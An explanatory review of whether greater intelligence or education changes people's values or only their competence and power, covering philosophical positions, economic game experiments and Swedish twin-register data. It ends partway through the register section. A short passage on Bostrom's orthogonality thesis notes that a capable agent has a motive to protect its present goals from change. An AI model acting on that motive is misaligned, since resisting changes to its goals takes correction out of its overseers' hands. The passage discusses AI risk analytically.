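# Whether Greater Intelligence, Education and Moral Expertise Change How People Behave

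## What the question asks, and how competence, power and values are told apart

Psychologists, economists and philosophers have all asked whether people who are more intelligent, better educated or expert in ethics behave better than others, worse, or much the same. Psychologists and economists study laboratory games, records of crime, voting and giving, changes to the school-leaving age, and the habits of ethics teachers. Philosophers took up the question more than two thousand years earlier and disagreed from the beginning. Some held that wrongdoing is a kind of mistake that knowledge would cure, while others thought that people can use knowledge as readily for bad purposes as for good ones.

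Part of the dispute is about facts, but much of it arises because the same act can have different causes. A lawyer who declares all her income may care about other taxpayers, or she may have worked out the odds of an audit better than most people do. A manager who bullies his staff may have grown callous since his promotion, or he may always have wanted to bully people but lacked the chance. We can learn from such cases whether intelligence makes people good only if we separate what a person is able to do, what they can get away with, and what they care about.

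### Four terms

*Competence* is the ability to understand a situation and to choose and carry out actions that serve one's aims. Researchers measure it by intelligence tests, schooling or professional expertise, but none of these isolates competence. A university degree, for example, may also bring a better job and authority over other people.

That authority is *power*, meaning control over outcomes for others, with more options and less exposure to penalties. A prince who inherits a throne gains a great deal of power without becoming more competent.

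A person's *values* are what they care about for its own sake, including how much weight they give others' interests relative to their own. *Conduct* is what they do, as other people observe or record it, and it depends on their values, competence and power. Much of the research concerns one kind of conduct, *prosocial behaviour*: action that benefits others but requires some personal sacrifice, such as giving, volunteering or cooperating.

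### A simple model

Suppose that a person gives each available action a score and takes the action with the highest one:

score = (own gain) + a × (others' gain) − (expected penalty)

The letter a is the weight the person gives to other people's gains, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as the person's own. A harm to others counts as a negative gain. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Punishment can include disgrace or lost customers as well as fines. Doing nothing scores zero.

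A more competent person judges more accurately what an act will bring, whom it will hurt and how likely anyone is to find out, and is better at choosing and following through. Power gives a person more actions to choose from or removes the penalty for an act. A person's values change only when *a* changes.

Suppose a man has an a of 0.3, and an act would benefit him by 10, harm others by 20 and carry an expected penalty of 6. Its score is 10 − (0.3 × 20) − 6 = −2, so he refrains. Then he gains power and the penalty disappears. The score is now 10 − 6 = +4, so he acts. Later he learns that the true harm to others is 40, twice what he had believed. The score drops to 10 − 12 = −2, and he refrains again. To an observer, he would seem to have turned ruthless and then reformed, although his a was 0.3 throughout.

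Knowledge improved his behaviour in that story only because of which fact he learned. Suppose he had never gained power, and had instead discovered that the authorities hardly ever check, so that the expected penalty was really 1, not 6. The score would have risen from −2 to +3, and he would have gone ahead. Better estimates can make conduct better or worse, depending on what the truth is. And even an accurate estimate of the harm to others will not change what a man does if his a is zero.

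The model is crude, but good enough to distinguish the three kinds of change. People care more about their children than about strangers, so a single value of a isn't enough, and spite would require a negative value. Some people refuse to lie even when lying would score higher. The model also assumes that people do whatever scores highest, which many people don't.

### Three readings of the evidence

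On the *intact* reading, growing competence leaves values unchanged. On the *refined* reading, it improves them, so a rises. On the *eroded* reading, it weakens them, so a falls.

The readings lead to different predictions. If competence leaves values unchanged, more competent people should behave better when decency is in their interest, because they see this sooner. They should behave no better, and possibly worse, when cheating is in their interest and nobody is watching. The difference between them and other people should disappear when everyone has the same facts, options and exposure to penalties. If competence refines values, a difference should remain under those conditions, with more competent people giving up more for others even when no one will ever know. If competence erodes values, a difference should also remain, but more competent people should give up less, perhaps because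 they have become good at finding excuses.

All three claims are about what happens to a person as their competence grows. Simply comparing cleverer people with less clever ones is weak evidence for any of these claims, because the same kind of home may make children both cleverer and kinder.

A worse difficulty is that conduct alone often fits more than one explanation. In the earlier example, the act brings 10 and carries no penalty. The man with an a of 0.3, who knows that it costs others 40, scores it at −2, and so does a woman with an a of 0.6 who believes that it costs them 20. Both refrain, he because he is better informed and she because she cares twice as much. Bad behaviour can also have more than one explanation. If the penalty is 6 and the cost to others is 20, a person whose a has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1 scores the act at +2 and goes ahead. A person whose a is still 0.3 also goes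 ahead after finding out that the penalty is really 1.

Observing the same person under different conditions helps to narrow down a. If the person refrains when the penalty is 6, a must be above 0.2, because at 0.2 the score is exactly zero. If the same person acts once the penalty is removed, a must be below 0.5. An investigator can then conclude that a is between 0.2 and 0.5, but only if they know that the person believed both times that the cost to others was 20.

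Blood donation is an everyday case that comes close to a clean test. The philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) describes the British blood service, whose donors receive no pay and no priority when they need blood themselves, and never learn who received theirs. When the social researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of them why they had first given, fewer than 2 percent offered a self-interested reason. That is good evidence that many people have an *a* above zero. Donation would be harder to use for comparing graduates with everyone else, because a gap between the groups might only reflect differences in free time.

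### Where the readings come from

The idea that wrongdoing is a failure of competence goes back at least to Socrates. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates attacks the common opinion that a man can know what is best and do something else because pleasure has overcome him. He first gets his listeners to agree that the good is the pleasant and the bad is the painful, counted over the long run. He then replaces "pleasure" with "good" in the common explanation, so that a man does what he knows is bad because the good has overcome him, which sounds absurd. Socrates argues that this can only mean the man has accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good, and that nobody would do so without misjudging their sizes. People make this mistake because near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do to the eye, so they need an art of measurement. By the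 end, Plato has everyone present agree that no one willingly pursues what he thinks is evil.

Socrates weighs only the agent's own pleasure and pain. His examples are food, drink and sex that end in disease and poverty. In the model's terms, he is correcting the agent's estimate of their own gain, and so far he has not addressed the weight they give to others. To get from prudence to virtue he needs a further premise, that honourable acts are also good and pleasant for the person who does them, and his listeners grant it rather easily. A thief who lives comfortably to a great age is at least an awkward case for that premise. If Socrates were right, teaching people about good and bad would be enough to improve their conduct. He notices that this conflicts with where he began, since he first doubted that anyone can teach virtue and ends by arguing that virtue is knowledge, which ought to make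 it teachable.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, and it is praiseworthy if the goal is noble and "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom takes long experience of particular cases, which is why he says the young can become mathematicians but not practically wise. It also requires cleverness, and it requires good character because wickedness distorts a person's view of which goals are worth pursuing. Since nobody can be practically wise without being good on this account, the link between wisdom and good conduct is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. The competence that psychologists measure is much closer to Aristotle's cleverness.

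He also saw that good intentions need competence. He writes that children are often kind or brave by nature, but that these qualities do harm without reason, just as a strong body that moves without sight falls heavily. Such a person has a high a but bad estimates. Better estimates improve the person's conduct without any change in values.

Some people judge correctly and act badly anyway. In the illustration, this would be a man who scores the act at −2 and does it. Socrates denied that this happens. Aristotle replies in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the denial contradicts the observed facts, and explains that a person can have knowledge without using it. A man overcome by anger or appetite has his knowledge only in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk has it. He may still say the right words, but a drunk can recite verses too, and beginners in a science can repeat its phrases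 before they understand them. Aristotle partly agrees with Socrates, because he says that passion overpowers the person's grasp of the particular case and leaves the general knowledge of right and wrong intact.

Competence, as defined above, includes carrying out one's decisions, so greater self-control increases competence and does not change a. But the remark about recited phrases is more serious, because a person can talk about ethics fluently, as an actor speaks lines, without having taken any of it in.

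David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, made the classic argument for the intact reading. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reasoning either relates ideas to one another, as mathematics does, or discovers causes and effects, and that neither moves anyone to act on its own. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and without that desire the sum wouldn't affect what he does. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

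Hume allows that a passion can be unreasonable in two ways: it may rest on a false belief, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't work. Information can correct both. In his example, I want a fruit because I think it is delicious, and I stop wanting it when you convince me that I am wrong. This is the competence step of the illustration, where a corrected belief changes the act. Where neither error is present, Hume holds that no preference is contrary to reason, even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or accepting total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. The first preference corresponds to a value of *a* near zero and the second to an enormous one, and no argument from facts alone can show that either is mistaken.

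Hume's argument is not enough to establish the intact reading, because it concerns only what reasoning can do by itself. Schooling might still change what people care about by other means, such as company, habit or example. Hume also warns that some passions, including benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. An unusually kind person may therefore seem unusually rational.

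Singer makes the best-known modern case for the refined reading. He compares reasoning to an escalator, which a person may step onto meaning to go a few metres and then find hard to get off before the end. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" will not persuade the rest, so they learn to argue from a position in which their own interests are some among many. Anyone who accepts that their interests have no special standing within their society just because they are theirs must, to be consistent, accept that their society has no special standing among other societies just because it is theirs. Singer extends the argument to all human beings and then to every animal that can feel pain. One of his historical examples is French inheritance law. France used to confiscate foreigners' property when they died, until the revolutionary assembly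 abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon later brought back part of the restriction, and France dropped it for good in 1819.

Singer grants Hume that a conclusion of this kind can move people only if reason has some desire to work with. He thinks the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions provides one. He admits this motive can be weak. Swindlers reason brilliantly, and 94 percent of Britons, many of them able to follow the argument, gave no blood. A person can even use impartial language in public and pursue self-interest in private without inconsistency, if self-interest was the ruling principle all along. Singer concludes that reasoning widens concern across a society as a whole but need not do so in the individual. Laws and public standards could therefore improve as a society reasons together,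 even if its cleverest members behaved no better than anyone else, and a study that compares individuals would miss the improvement.

Singer also cited the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that children progress through stages of moral reasoning from self-interest to impartial principle. But he called the theory an interesting speculation and noted that Kohlberg's scoring may favour children who are good with words. In a 2011 afterword, Singer withdrew part of his argument. He now counted the statement that my interests are no more *important* than yours as a moral claim, and said his earlier view, which treated rival moral principles as mere preferences, had given him no way to call it true. He had become more open to objective reasons for action, of the kind that the philosopher Derek Parfit defends. But he accepted that someone may have a reason to give to Oxfam and have no desire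 to give. In terms of the model, a person's opinion about what *a* ought to be can change while *a* stays the same.

None of these writers defends the eroded reading, although Singer's private egoist shows how someone could benefit from being skilled in moral argument without intending to act on the arguments.

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gives the most general statement of the view that intelligence and values are separate. Its *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense,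 but he can plan as well as anybody. Bostrom draws support from Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move people to act, but his thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can do so by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent agent might never come to hold them.

The thesis is about what is possible, while the intact reading is about what happens to people. The thesis would still hold if all clever humans were kinder than the rest, since human minds, as Bostrom puts it, form a small and fairly tight cluster among all possible minds. He gives one reason to expect a capable agent's values to stay the same. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still holds them later, so it has a motive to protect them from change. Humans are more willing to let their values change. Someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have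 a child, expecting to love it for its own sake.

The answer matters in debates about AI risk because, if greater intelligence reliably improved values, a machine far more intelligent than any human could be expected to turn out benevolent without special effort. Bostrom concludes that we cannot assume this. Soares (2022) claims in *A central AI alignment problem* that AI capabilities will generalize further than alignment, meaning the fit between a system's aims and those its makers intended. That claim is disputed, and evidence about humans has some bearing on it because they are the most closely studied case of minds that differ in ability.

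## Laboratory games: do people with higher test scores cooperate more?

In a laboratory game, the experimenter decides what each choice pays, who will hear about it and whether the players will meet again. Researchers can therefore change the rewards for prudence and see whose behaviour changes. Much of the work on test scores and cooperation uses a game called the *prisoner's dilemma*.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

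Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, set the payoffs at 48 units each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 50 and the other gets 12.

A player who cares only about their own earnings and will never meet the partner again should defect. Defecting earns 50 instead of 48 if the partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. But if the partner reasons the same way, both end up with 25 when they could have had 48.

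Even a little concern for the partner can change this. In the simple model, where *a* is the weight a player gives to the partner's gains, cooperating with a cooperator scores 48 + 48a and defecting scores 50 + 12a, so cooperation is better once *a* exceeds 2/36, or about 0.06. If the player expects the partner to defect, cooperating scores 12 + 50a and defecting scores 25 + 25a, so cooperation is better only if *a* exceeds 0.52. A player's choice in a single game therefore depends on what they expect the partner to do as well as on how much they care, and someone who expects cooperation can look kinder than someone with the same values who expects defection.

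Repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. After each round of the repeated game, a computer randomly determines whether the same two people play another. Economists call the chance of another round the *continuation probability*. At 0.75 a pair plays four rounds on average, and at 0.5 it plays two.

Consider two simple plans. One is to defect always. The other is to cooperate until the partner defects, and then to defect for as long as the game lasts. These are a player's average total earnings:

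| Plans | Total at 0.75 | Total at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate until betrayed | 4 × 48 = 192 | 2 × 48 = 96 |
| Player always defects, partner cooperates until betrayed | 50 + (3 × 25) = 125 | 50 + 25 = 75 |
| Player cooperates until betrayed, partner always defects | 12 + (3 × 25) = 87 | 12 + 25 = 37 |
| Both always defect | 4 × 25 = 100 | 2 × 25 = 50 |

Suppose the partner is a cooperator with probability p and otherwise always defects. At 0.75, cooperating gains 192 − 125 = 67 against a cooperator and loses 100 − 87 = 13 against a defector. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if 67p is greater than 13(1 − p), so p must be above 13/80, or about 16 percent. At 0.5, the gain shrinks to 96 − 75 = 21 while the loss is still 13, so p must be above 13/34, or about 38 percent.

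None of this requires concern for the partner. A perfectly selfish player who can do the calculation will cooperate at 0.75 unless they think nearly everyone else will defect. At 0.5, the same player must expect much more cooperation from others. If competence doesn't change values, more able players should cooperate more than others at 0.75, where cooperation is profitable, but not reliably so at 0.5.

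### Groups sorted by test score

Proto and colleagues tested this on students at the University of Warwick, most of whom had no training in game theory. The students first took a Raven test, which measures nonverbal reasoning by asking people to choose the missing piece of a pattern. Two days later they returned to play in sessions that the experimenters had sorted into higher and lower scorers, without telling the students how they had been sorted. When the experimenters later asked roughly 100 of the students to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence. In each session the students played a series of repeated games for 45 minutes, with a new anonymous partner for each game.

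At a continuation probability of 0.75, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups began by cooperating about equally often. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring groups and was about 40 percent in the low-scoring ones. At a probability of 0.5, with the same payoffs, cooperation was low in both and did not clearly differ between them.

Cooperation rose in one high-scoring session at 0.5, which the economists set aside as an anomaly. Readers may be wary of that, though such a session is possible. Even at 0.5, cooperating earns more once more than 38 percent of the others cooperate, so a group that happens to start with enough cooperators can keep cooperating.

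The researchers also tried games in which nobody gains by breaking an agreement. In a *stag hunt*, two players who both hunt the stag get 48 units each. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Once both are hunting the stag, a player who switches to the hare immediately loses 23 units. High and low scorers both settled on the stag quickly and stayed with it. In another game, players did best by taking turns receiving the larger share. High scorers were slightly quicker to discover this, but once a pair had begun to alternate, both groups mostly kept to the pattern.

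The gap appeared where players had to choose between a small gain now and a larger one later. Proto and colleagues attribute it to mistakes in carrying out a plan. They draw on a finding by the psychologist John Duncan and others about *goal neglect*, which is failing to apply a rule that one could recite if asked. In Duncan's task, people see pairs of characters and read out the letters on one side, ignoring any numbers, until a plus or minus sign signals whether to stay on that side or switch. People with lower test scores more often fail to act on the sign.

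In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding lapse is to defect right after a round in which both players cooperated. The defector gains 2 units but, if the partner retaliates from then on, loses 23 units a round over an expected three further rounds, or 69 in all. Low scorers defected in this way significantly more often than high scorers. Each lapse tends to provoke retaliation, which makes the next partner warier, so a small difference in the rate of mistakes can grow over 45 minutes into a large difference in cooperation. High scorers were at least as ready as low scorers to punish a defection.

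The economists also estimated which plans the players were following in the last five games at 0.75. In the low-scoring groups, about 44 percent were always defecting. They would have earned 28 percent more by cooperating conditionally, because over half of the people around them were doing so, far above the 16 percent needed to make it the more profitable plan. Their defection hurt their partners but also reduced their own earnings, so it is difficult to attribute it to selfishness.

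After the games, some players explained why they had cooperated. High and low scorers were about equally likely to agree that it felt like the right thing to do, or that it made them feel nice. Players had nothing at stake when they gave these answers, so I would not rely much on them alone.

A comparison with personality is more convincing. Proto and colleagues sorted other students by *agreeableness*, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often in the first round, before anyone had learned anything, but the difference had mostly faded by the end. That is roughly what one would expect if some people care more about others. Groups sorted by test scores showed the opposite pattern, with no difference at the start and a large one later. If students with higher scores had cared more about their partners, they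 should have cooperated more in the first round, and at 0.5 as well.

### Mixed groups, and players who know each other's scores

People seldom deal only with others of similar ability. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) ran the same game, with a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round, with 214 students in Heidelberg. Half played in groups sorted by test score, and the rest played in groups that mixed high and low scorers.

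Mixing helped the low scorers more than it hurt the high scorers. Over the first 20 games, students in the sorted low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percent less often than students in mixed groups and earned 5.6 units less per round. Students in the sorted high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percent more often than those in mixed groups and earned 2.5 units more. That advantage disappeared in later games, while the low scorers' disadvantage persisted. Cooperation in the Heidelberg low-scoring groups still rose over time, though more slowly than in other groups, so the 40 percent figure from Warwick is not a fixed limit for people with those scores.

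After a partner defected on them, high scorers in mixed groups were less likely to go back to cooperating than high scorers who played only with each other. The economists explain this with a model in which players make two kinds of error. A player may lose track of where they are in their own plan, for example by forgetting that the partner has just defected, or may know what to do but press the wrong button. Higher scorers made fewer errors of both kinds.

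Players in the model can follow one of three plans. Under *tit for tat*, a player copies the partner's last move, and so forgives a partner who returns to cooperation. Under the second plan, a player cooperates until the partner defects, then never cooperates again. Under the third, a player always defects. Players gradually move towards whichever plan is earning most. If they rarely slip from their plans, tit for tat does well because cooperation can recover after a slip. As slips become more common, cooperation keeps breaking down and forgiving helps less. If players follow their plans no more reliably than a coin toss, only constant defection survives.

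So a population of people with identical values can become harsher just because its members make more mistakes. Someone treated harshly, perhaps after defecting by accident, would find it hard to tell whether their partner was unkind or only harsh. But the Heidelberg students were assigned to their groups, so it is far more plausible that the high scorers adjusted to the people in their group than that they cared less about others in one group than in another.

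None of these players knew their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2021), 100 students played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.75. In half of the sessions, each player saw their own Raven score and an approximate score for their partner.

Players cooperated less when they could see the scores. By the tenth game, they opened with cooperation about 15 percentage points less often than players who could not see them. This was mainly due to the higher scorer in each pair, whose odds of opening with cooperation fell by more than three quarters when they could see that they had outscored their partner. Lower scorers did not change their behaviour significantly, and their odds of cooperating in the first round while their partner defected rose by about 80 percent. Higher scorers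 did not earn more by cooperating less, and in the second half of the session they returned to roughly the usual rate of cooperation.

It is unclear whether the higher scorers wanted to take advantage of weaker players or did not trust them. In the 2021 version, Lambrecht and colleagues describe the higher scorers as trying to earn more, but in the abstract of the published version (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024), they write that the higher scorers trusted their partners less. The difference matters because exploiting someone suggests a low *a*, while distrust is compatible with almost any value of *a*.

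The payoffs favour distrust, because defecting on someone who always cooperates gains only 2 extra units a round, while cooperating with someone who always defects loses 13. Higher scorers also had some reason for caution, since lower scorers in the same data tended to open with cooperation less often. But the higher scorers' later return to cooperation suggests they were too cautious.

In another game, the *battle of the sexes*, two players earn something only if they settle on the same one of two outcomes, and each prefers a different one. When the favoured player got 48 and the other got 25, higher scorers who could see the scores pressed harder for their own favourite, and lower scorers earned less as a result. When the split was 48 to 12, higher scorers gave way more often and lower scorers earned more. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the stark inequality made the scores a convenient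 way of deciding who should have the larger share, perhaps as a kind of compensation. A general improvement or decline in values would not make the same sort of person pushy in one version of the game and generous in the other.

### Evidence from colleges and truck drivers

In *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), Garett Jones compared 36 prisoner's dilemma studies run at different colleges, using each college's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Students cooperated roughly 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points higher their college's average was.

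The weakness is that Jones had only the average scores for whole colleges, not the scores of the individual players. Colleges with high admission scores also tend to have richer students, and they may differ in how well students know and trust one another. Even if ability does affect cooperation, college averages cannot show whether able individuals cooperate more or whether everybody cooperates more when the people around them are able. The second is a serious possibility, because low scorers at Heidelberg cooperated more when high scorers were around.

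A later experiment with individual scores had a similar result. According to *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2017), Omar Al-Ubaydli and others found that a player's own ability did not predict whether they would cooperate in a ten-round game, but the pair's average ability did predict whether the two would cooperate with each other.

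Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) studied 1,000 trainee truck drivers rather than university students, and tested their numeracy, planning and non-verbal reasoning. *Individual differences in competent consumer choice* reports that trainees with better scores were more likely to finish a course whose cost they had to repay if they dropped out, which is a fair example of competence. The trainees also played a game in which one person moved first and the other responded, and the two never met again.

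People with higher test scores were more generous when they moved first. This may be mostly because they were more willing to take risks, since a first mover can't be sure that the other player will be generous in return. The effect of test scores was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for attitudes to risk. A person who moves second has nothing left to gain by being generous. People with higher scores still gave more than others did in reply to a generous first move, and less in reply to an ungenerous one.

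Prudence can't explain why high scorers repaid generosity more, and neither can a simple model with one fixed value of *a*, because the weight seems to depend on how the partner has behaved. This looks like a real difference in values, specifically in reciprocity, since people who had just been stingy would have done better with a low scorer. But low scorers may believe in repaying kindness just as strongly and make more errors in applying their own rules, which would also make their average replies follow the first move less closely. I think the data as reported leave both possibilities open.

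### One meeting only

When two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma only once, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. A clever egoist should therefore defect, and an equally clever person who cares more about others should be distinguishable by cooperating.

In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), Kanazawa and Fontaine had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play a prisoner's dilemma. Each sat alone in a room and chose once whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs were 3 each if both cooperated, 1 each if both defected, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defected. The participants then took a reasoning test. Among those who scored in the upper part of the range, 37 percent had cooperated, compared with 53 percent of the rest.

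The obvious explanation is that the able students cared less. With these payoffs, someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect needs an *a* of about 0.43 to cooperate, and perhaps fewer high scorers had an *a* that high. Kanazawa and Fontaine instead argue that human brains evolved in small groups, where almost nobody was anonymous and people usually met again. They think less able people therefore still behave as though someone might find out, while more able people understand that nobody will in this unusual situation. In the simple model, this would mean that low scorers overestimate the penalty for defecting.

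The experiment included a test of this. Half of the students made their choice in front of a blank screen, and half in front of a video of a young man who seemed to be playing the same game and sometimes looked into the camera. Cooperation was 35 percent with the blank screen and 56 percent with the video. The effect was very large among the lower scorers and almost absent among the higher scorers, as the theory predicts, but the sample was too small to show that the two groups really differed in their response to the video.

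The main result is also fragile. The percentages correspond to 20 of 38 lower scorers and 11 of 30 higher scorers, so the gap would have vanished if five more higher scorers had cooperated. Nearly everyone in the experiment was also well above average in ability, so the result is a poor guide to people in general.

A better design has the same people play both one-off and repeated games. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues did this with 162 students in Spain. They first measured each student's abstract reasoning and how much of 10 euros the student would give to a stranger. They then split the students into four groups, according to whether they were high or low on each measure, so that everyone played with people like themselves. Each student played ten one-off games with changing partners, followed by three repeated games of ten rounds each.

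Students with higher reasoning scores cooperated less in the one-off games but more in the first repeated game. Their concern for others is unlikely to have reversed within an hour and a half, but in the repeated game players could return each other's cooperation. All the students played the one-off games first, so practice may have had some influence, but it is hard to see why practice alone would reverse the relationship.

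These repeated games had a known last round, which complicates the theory. A strictly logical player would defect in round ten because no future rounds remain. Expecting the partner to do the same, the player would have no reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to round one. The high scorers did not follow this reasoning to its conclusion, which is to defect in every round. That strategy is best only if the partner follows it too, and a player who can build a reputation for cooperating in the early rounds may earn much more.

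Students who were more generous with the 10 euros also expected more cooperation from strangers, and cooperated more themselves in the early one-off games. High reasoning ability counteracted the effect of generosity on cooperation in the one-off games and strengthened it in the first repeated game. By the later repeated games, neither trait made much difference because nearly everyone had learned that cooperation was worthwhile.

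Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also describe work by Toshio Yamagishi and others that fits with theirs. People whose choices consistently maximised their own earnings tended to have higher test scores. But Yamagishi's group concluded that such people might be selfish only when they expected no later consequences, and that they were good at long-term planning. This comes close to describing a person with low *a* and high competence. It doesn't describe intelligent people as a whole, many of whom are generous players.

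### Giving money away

Even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, people's choices depend on both their values and their guesses about what their partner will do. The *dictator game* removes the guessing, because one person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give a stranger who has no say.

It also shows a fault in the simple model. Giving away 1 euro costs the giver 1 and adds only *a*, so anyone who cares less about a stranger than about themselves should give nothing. Yet about 80 percent of the Spanish students gave something, and the average gift was 2 euros out of 10. Evidently, people either put more weight on the first euro that goes to someone who has none, or dislike thinking of themselves as someone who gives nothing.

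Of the 78 students with high reasoning scores, 32 (41 percent) were in the more generous half, compared with 42 (50 percent) of the other 84. Chance could easily produce such a difference in samples of this size.

Kanazawa and Fontaine summarise two further studies that reached different results. Ru Han and colleagues (2012) found that highly intelligent Chinese children gave as much as their classmates in the dictator game. The two groups also behaved alike in the ordinary *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The intelligent children were more generous only in a complicated version in which the players swapped roles. They may have been quicker to notice that a child who will soon be on the receiving end has a selfish reason to make a good offer.

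Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte (2007) did find a link between intelligence and generosity. In their game, four people contributed to a common pot that paid out only if it reached a target. Those who put in more than their share had higher test scores than those who gave exactly their share or less. Millet and Dewitte suggest that generosity advertises intelligence, because able people can more easily earn back what they give away. But the participants had already watched the group miss its target twice, by 5 percent and then by 2 percent, so putting in a little extra was a sensible way to get their own payout. And people who gave exactly their share scored, if anything, slightly lower than those who gave less, which one would not expect if ability steadily made people kinder.

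Together, the giving studies show no consistent difference in either direction, but they might well miss a modest one. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of how personality relates to behaviour in six economic games, including the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. The average correlations for 51 traits ran from −0.18 to 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If even personality predicts so little about how people play, a few dozen players will rarely be enough to detect an effect of reasoning ability. Small gifts in a laboratory may also be a poor guide to larger gifts outside it. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) finds a strong positive association between intelligence and giving in Swedish registers.

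### Cheating when nobody can see

In a die-roll task, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more for a higher one. No one can prove that a particular person lied. But honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a group that averages 4.5 almost certainly contains some liars.

The economists Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol used this method in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2017). They asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die and gave them an extra half hour of leave for each point they reported. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance test reported lower numbers on average, which suggests they lied less. Ruffle and Tobol found the same pattern among 156 civilians who received cash instead.

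This is the hardest laboratory result to explain for anyone who thinks competence doesn't change values. Participants could earn more by cheating, nobody could detect it in an individual case, and there were none of the repeated dealings that made cooperation profitable at Warwick, so able people who cared only about themselves should have claimed a six. If nothing else explained the result, it would be good evidence that able people care more, at least about honesty.

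There are other possible explanations, though. More able soldiers may worry more that reporting a six will look suspicious, or they may want the extra leave less. Many soldiers with high scores will also have come from homes and schools that did more to teach them honesty, in which case their ability did not make them honest. The cash payments to civilians make the explanation about leave less likely, but they don't rule out upbringing. To rule it out, researchers would have to compare people of different ability who grew up in the same home.

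## Registers and surveys: giving, voting and crime by measured intelligence

Sweden keeps records that let researchers compare brothers of different ability who grew up in the same home. For decades nearly every Swedish man took an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when he enlisted for compulsory military service. Each resident also has a personal number that appears in tax, voting and vehicle records. Elinder and Erixson, two economists at Uppsala University, used these numbers to link the test scores of 1.2 million people to what they did decades later.

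Almost all of them were men born between 1951 and 1979. The test covered logic, verbal ability, spatial ability and technical understanding, and high scorers got better postings, so the men had a reason to try. Scores ran from 1 (an IQ below 76) to 9 (an IQ above 126), with a standard deviation of two points.

The economists chose three acts that at least partly benefit other people. A man counted as a donor if an approved charity had reported a gift from him of at least 200 kronor (about $20) between 2012 and 2015. He counted as a voter if he turned out for the 2009 European Parliament election, which more than half of the electorate skipped. The third act was having an eco-friendly car, which meant that someone in the man's household owned a car that could run on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

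Men with higher scores did all three more often. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* gives the published figures as relative increases in likelihood associated with each additional standard deviation, which were 40 percent for giving, 31 percent for voting and 14 percent for having such a car. In the working paper, the increase in giving was about 7 percentage points, from a base of roughly 17 percent.

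The pattern held across the whole range of scores. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest, and more than twice as likely as men with an average score, so a few men with severe difficulties can't account for it. Among about 3,200 women who had volunteered for service, higher scorers also gave and voted more, but their scores had no clear link with cars.

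### Comparing twins

A clever man is more likely than others to have had clever, prosperous parents, who may have taught him to give. The economists therefore compared twin brothers with each other. Suppose that a man's tendency to give is

b × (test score) + f + e

where f is everything he shares with his twin, such as parents, home and neighbourhood, and e is everything else about him. Subtracting one twin's tendency from the other's removes f, which leaves

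difference in giving = b × (difference in score) + difference in e

If the twins' other differences are unrelated to their test scores, b is the effect of ability on giving. Only pairs with different scores help to estimate b, and in 70 percent of pairs the brothers' scores differed by at least a point.

| Act | Increase per standard deviation, all men (published) | Increase per standard deviation, within twin pairs (working paper) |
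|---|---|---|
| Gift to charity | 40% | 26% |
| Vote in 2009 | 31% | 11% |
| Eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

The within-pair figures come from 5,890 twin pairs. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that the published article used 5,786 pairs and that the difference in car ownership between brothers was no longer statistically significant. Shared background accounted for about half of the original association, so ability appeared about twice as important in comparisons across all the men as it did between twins.

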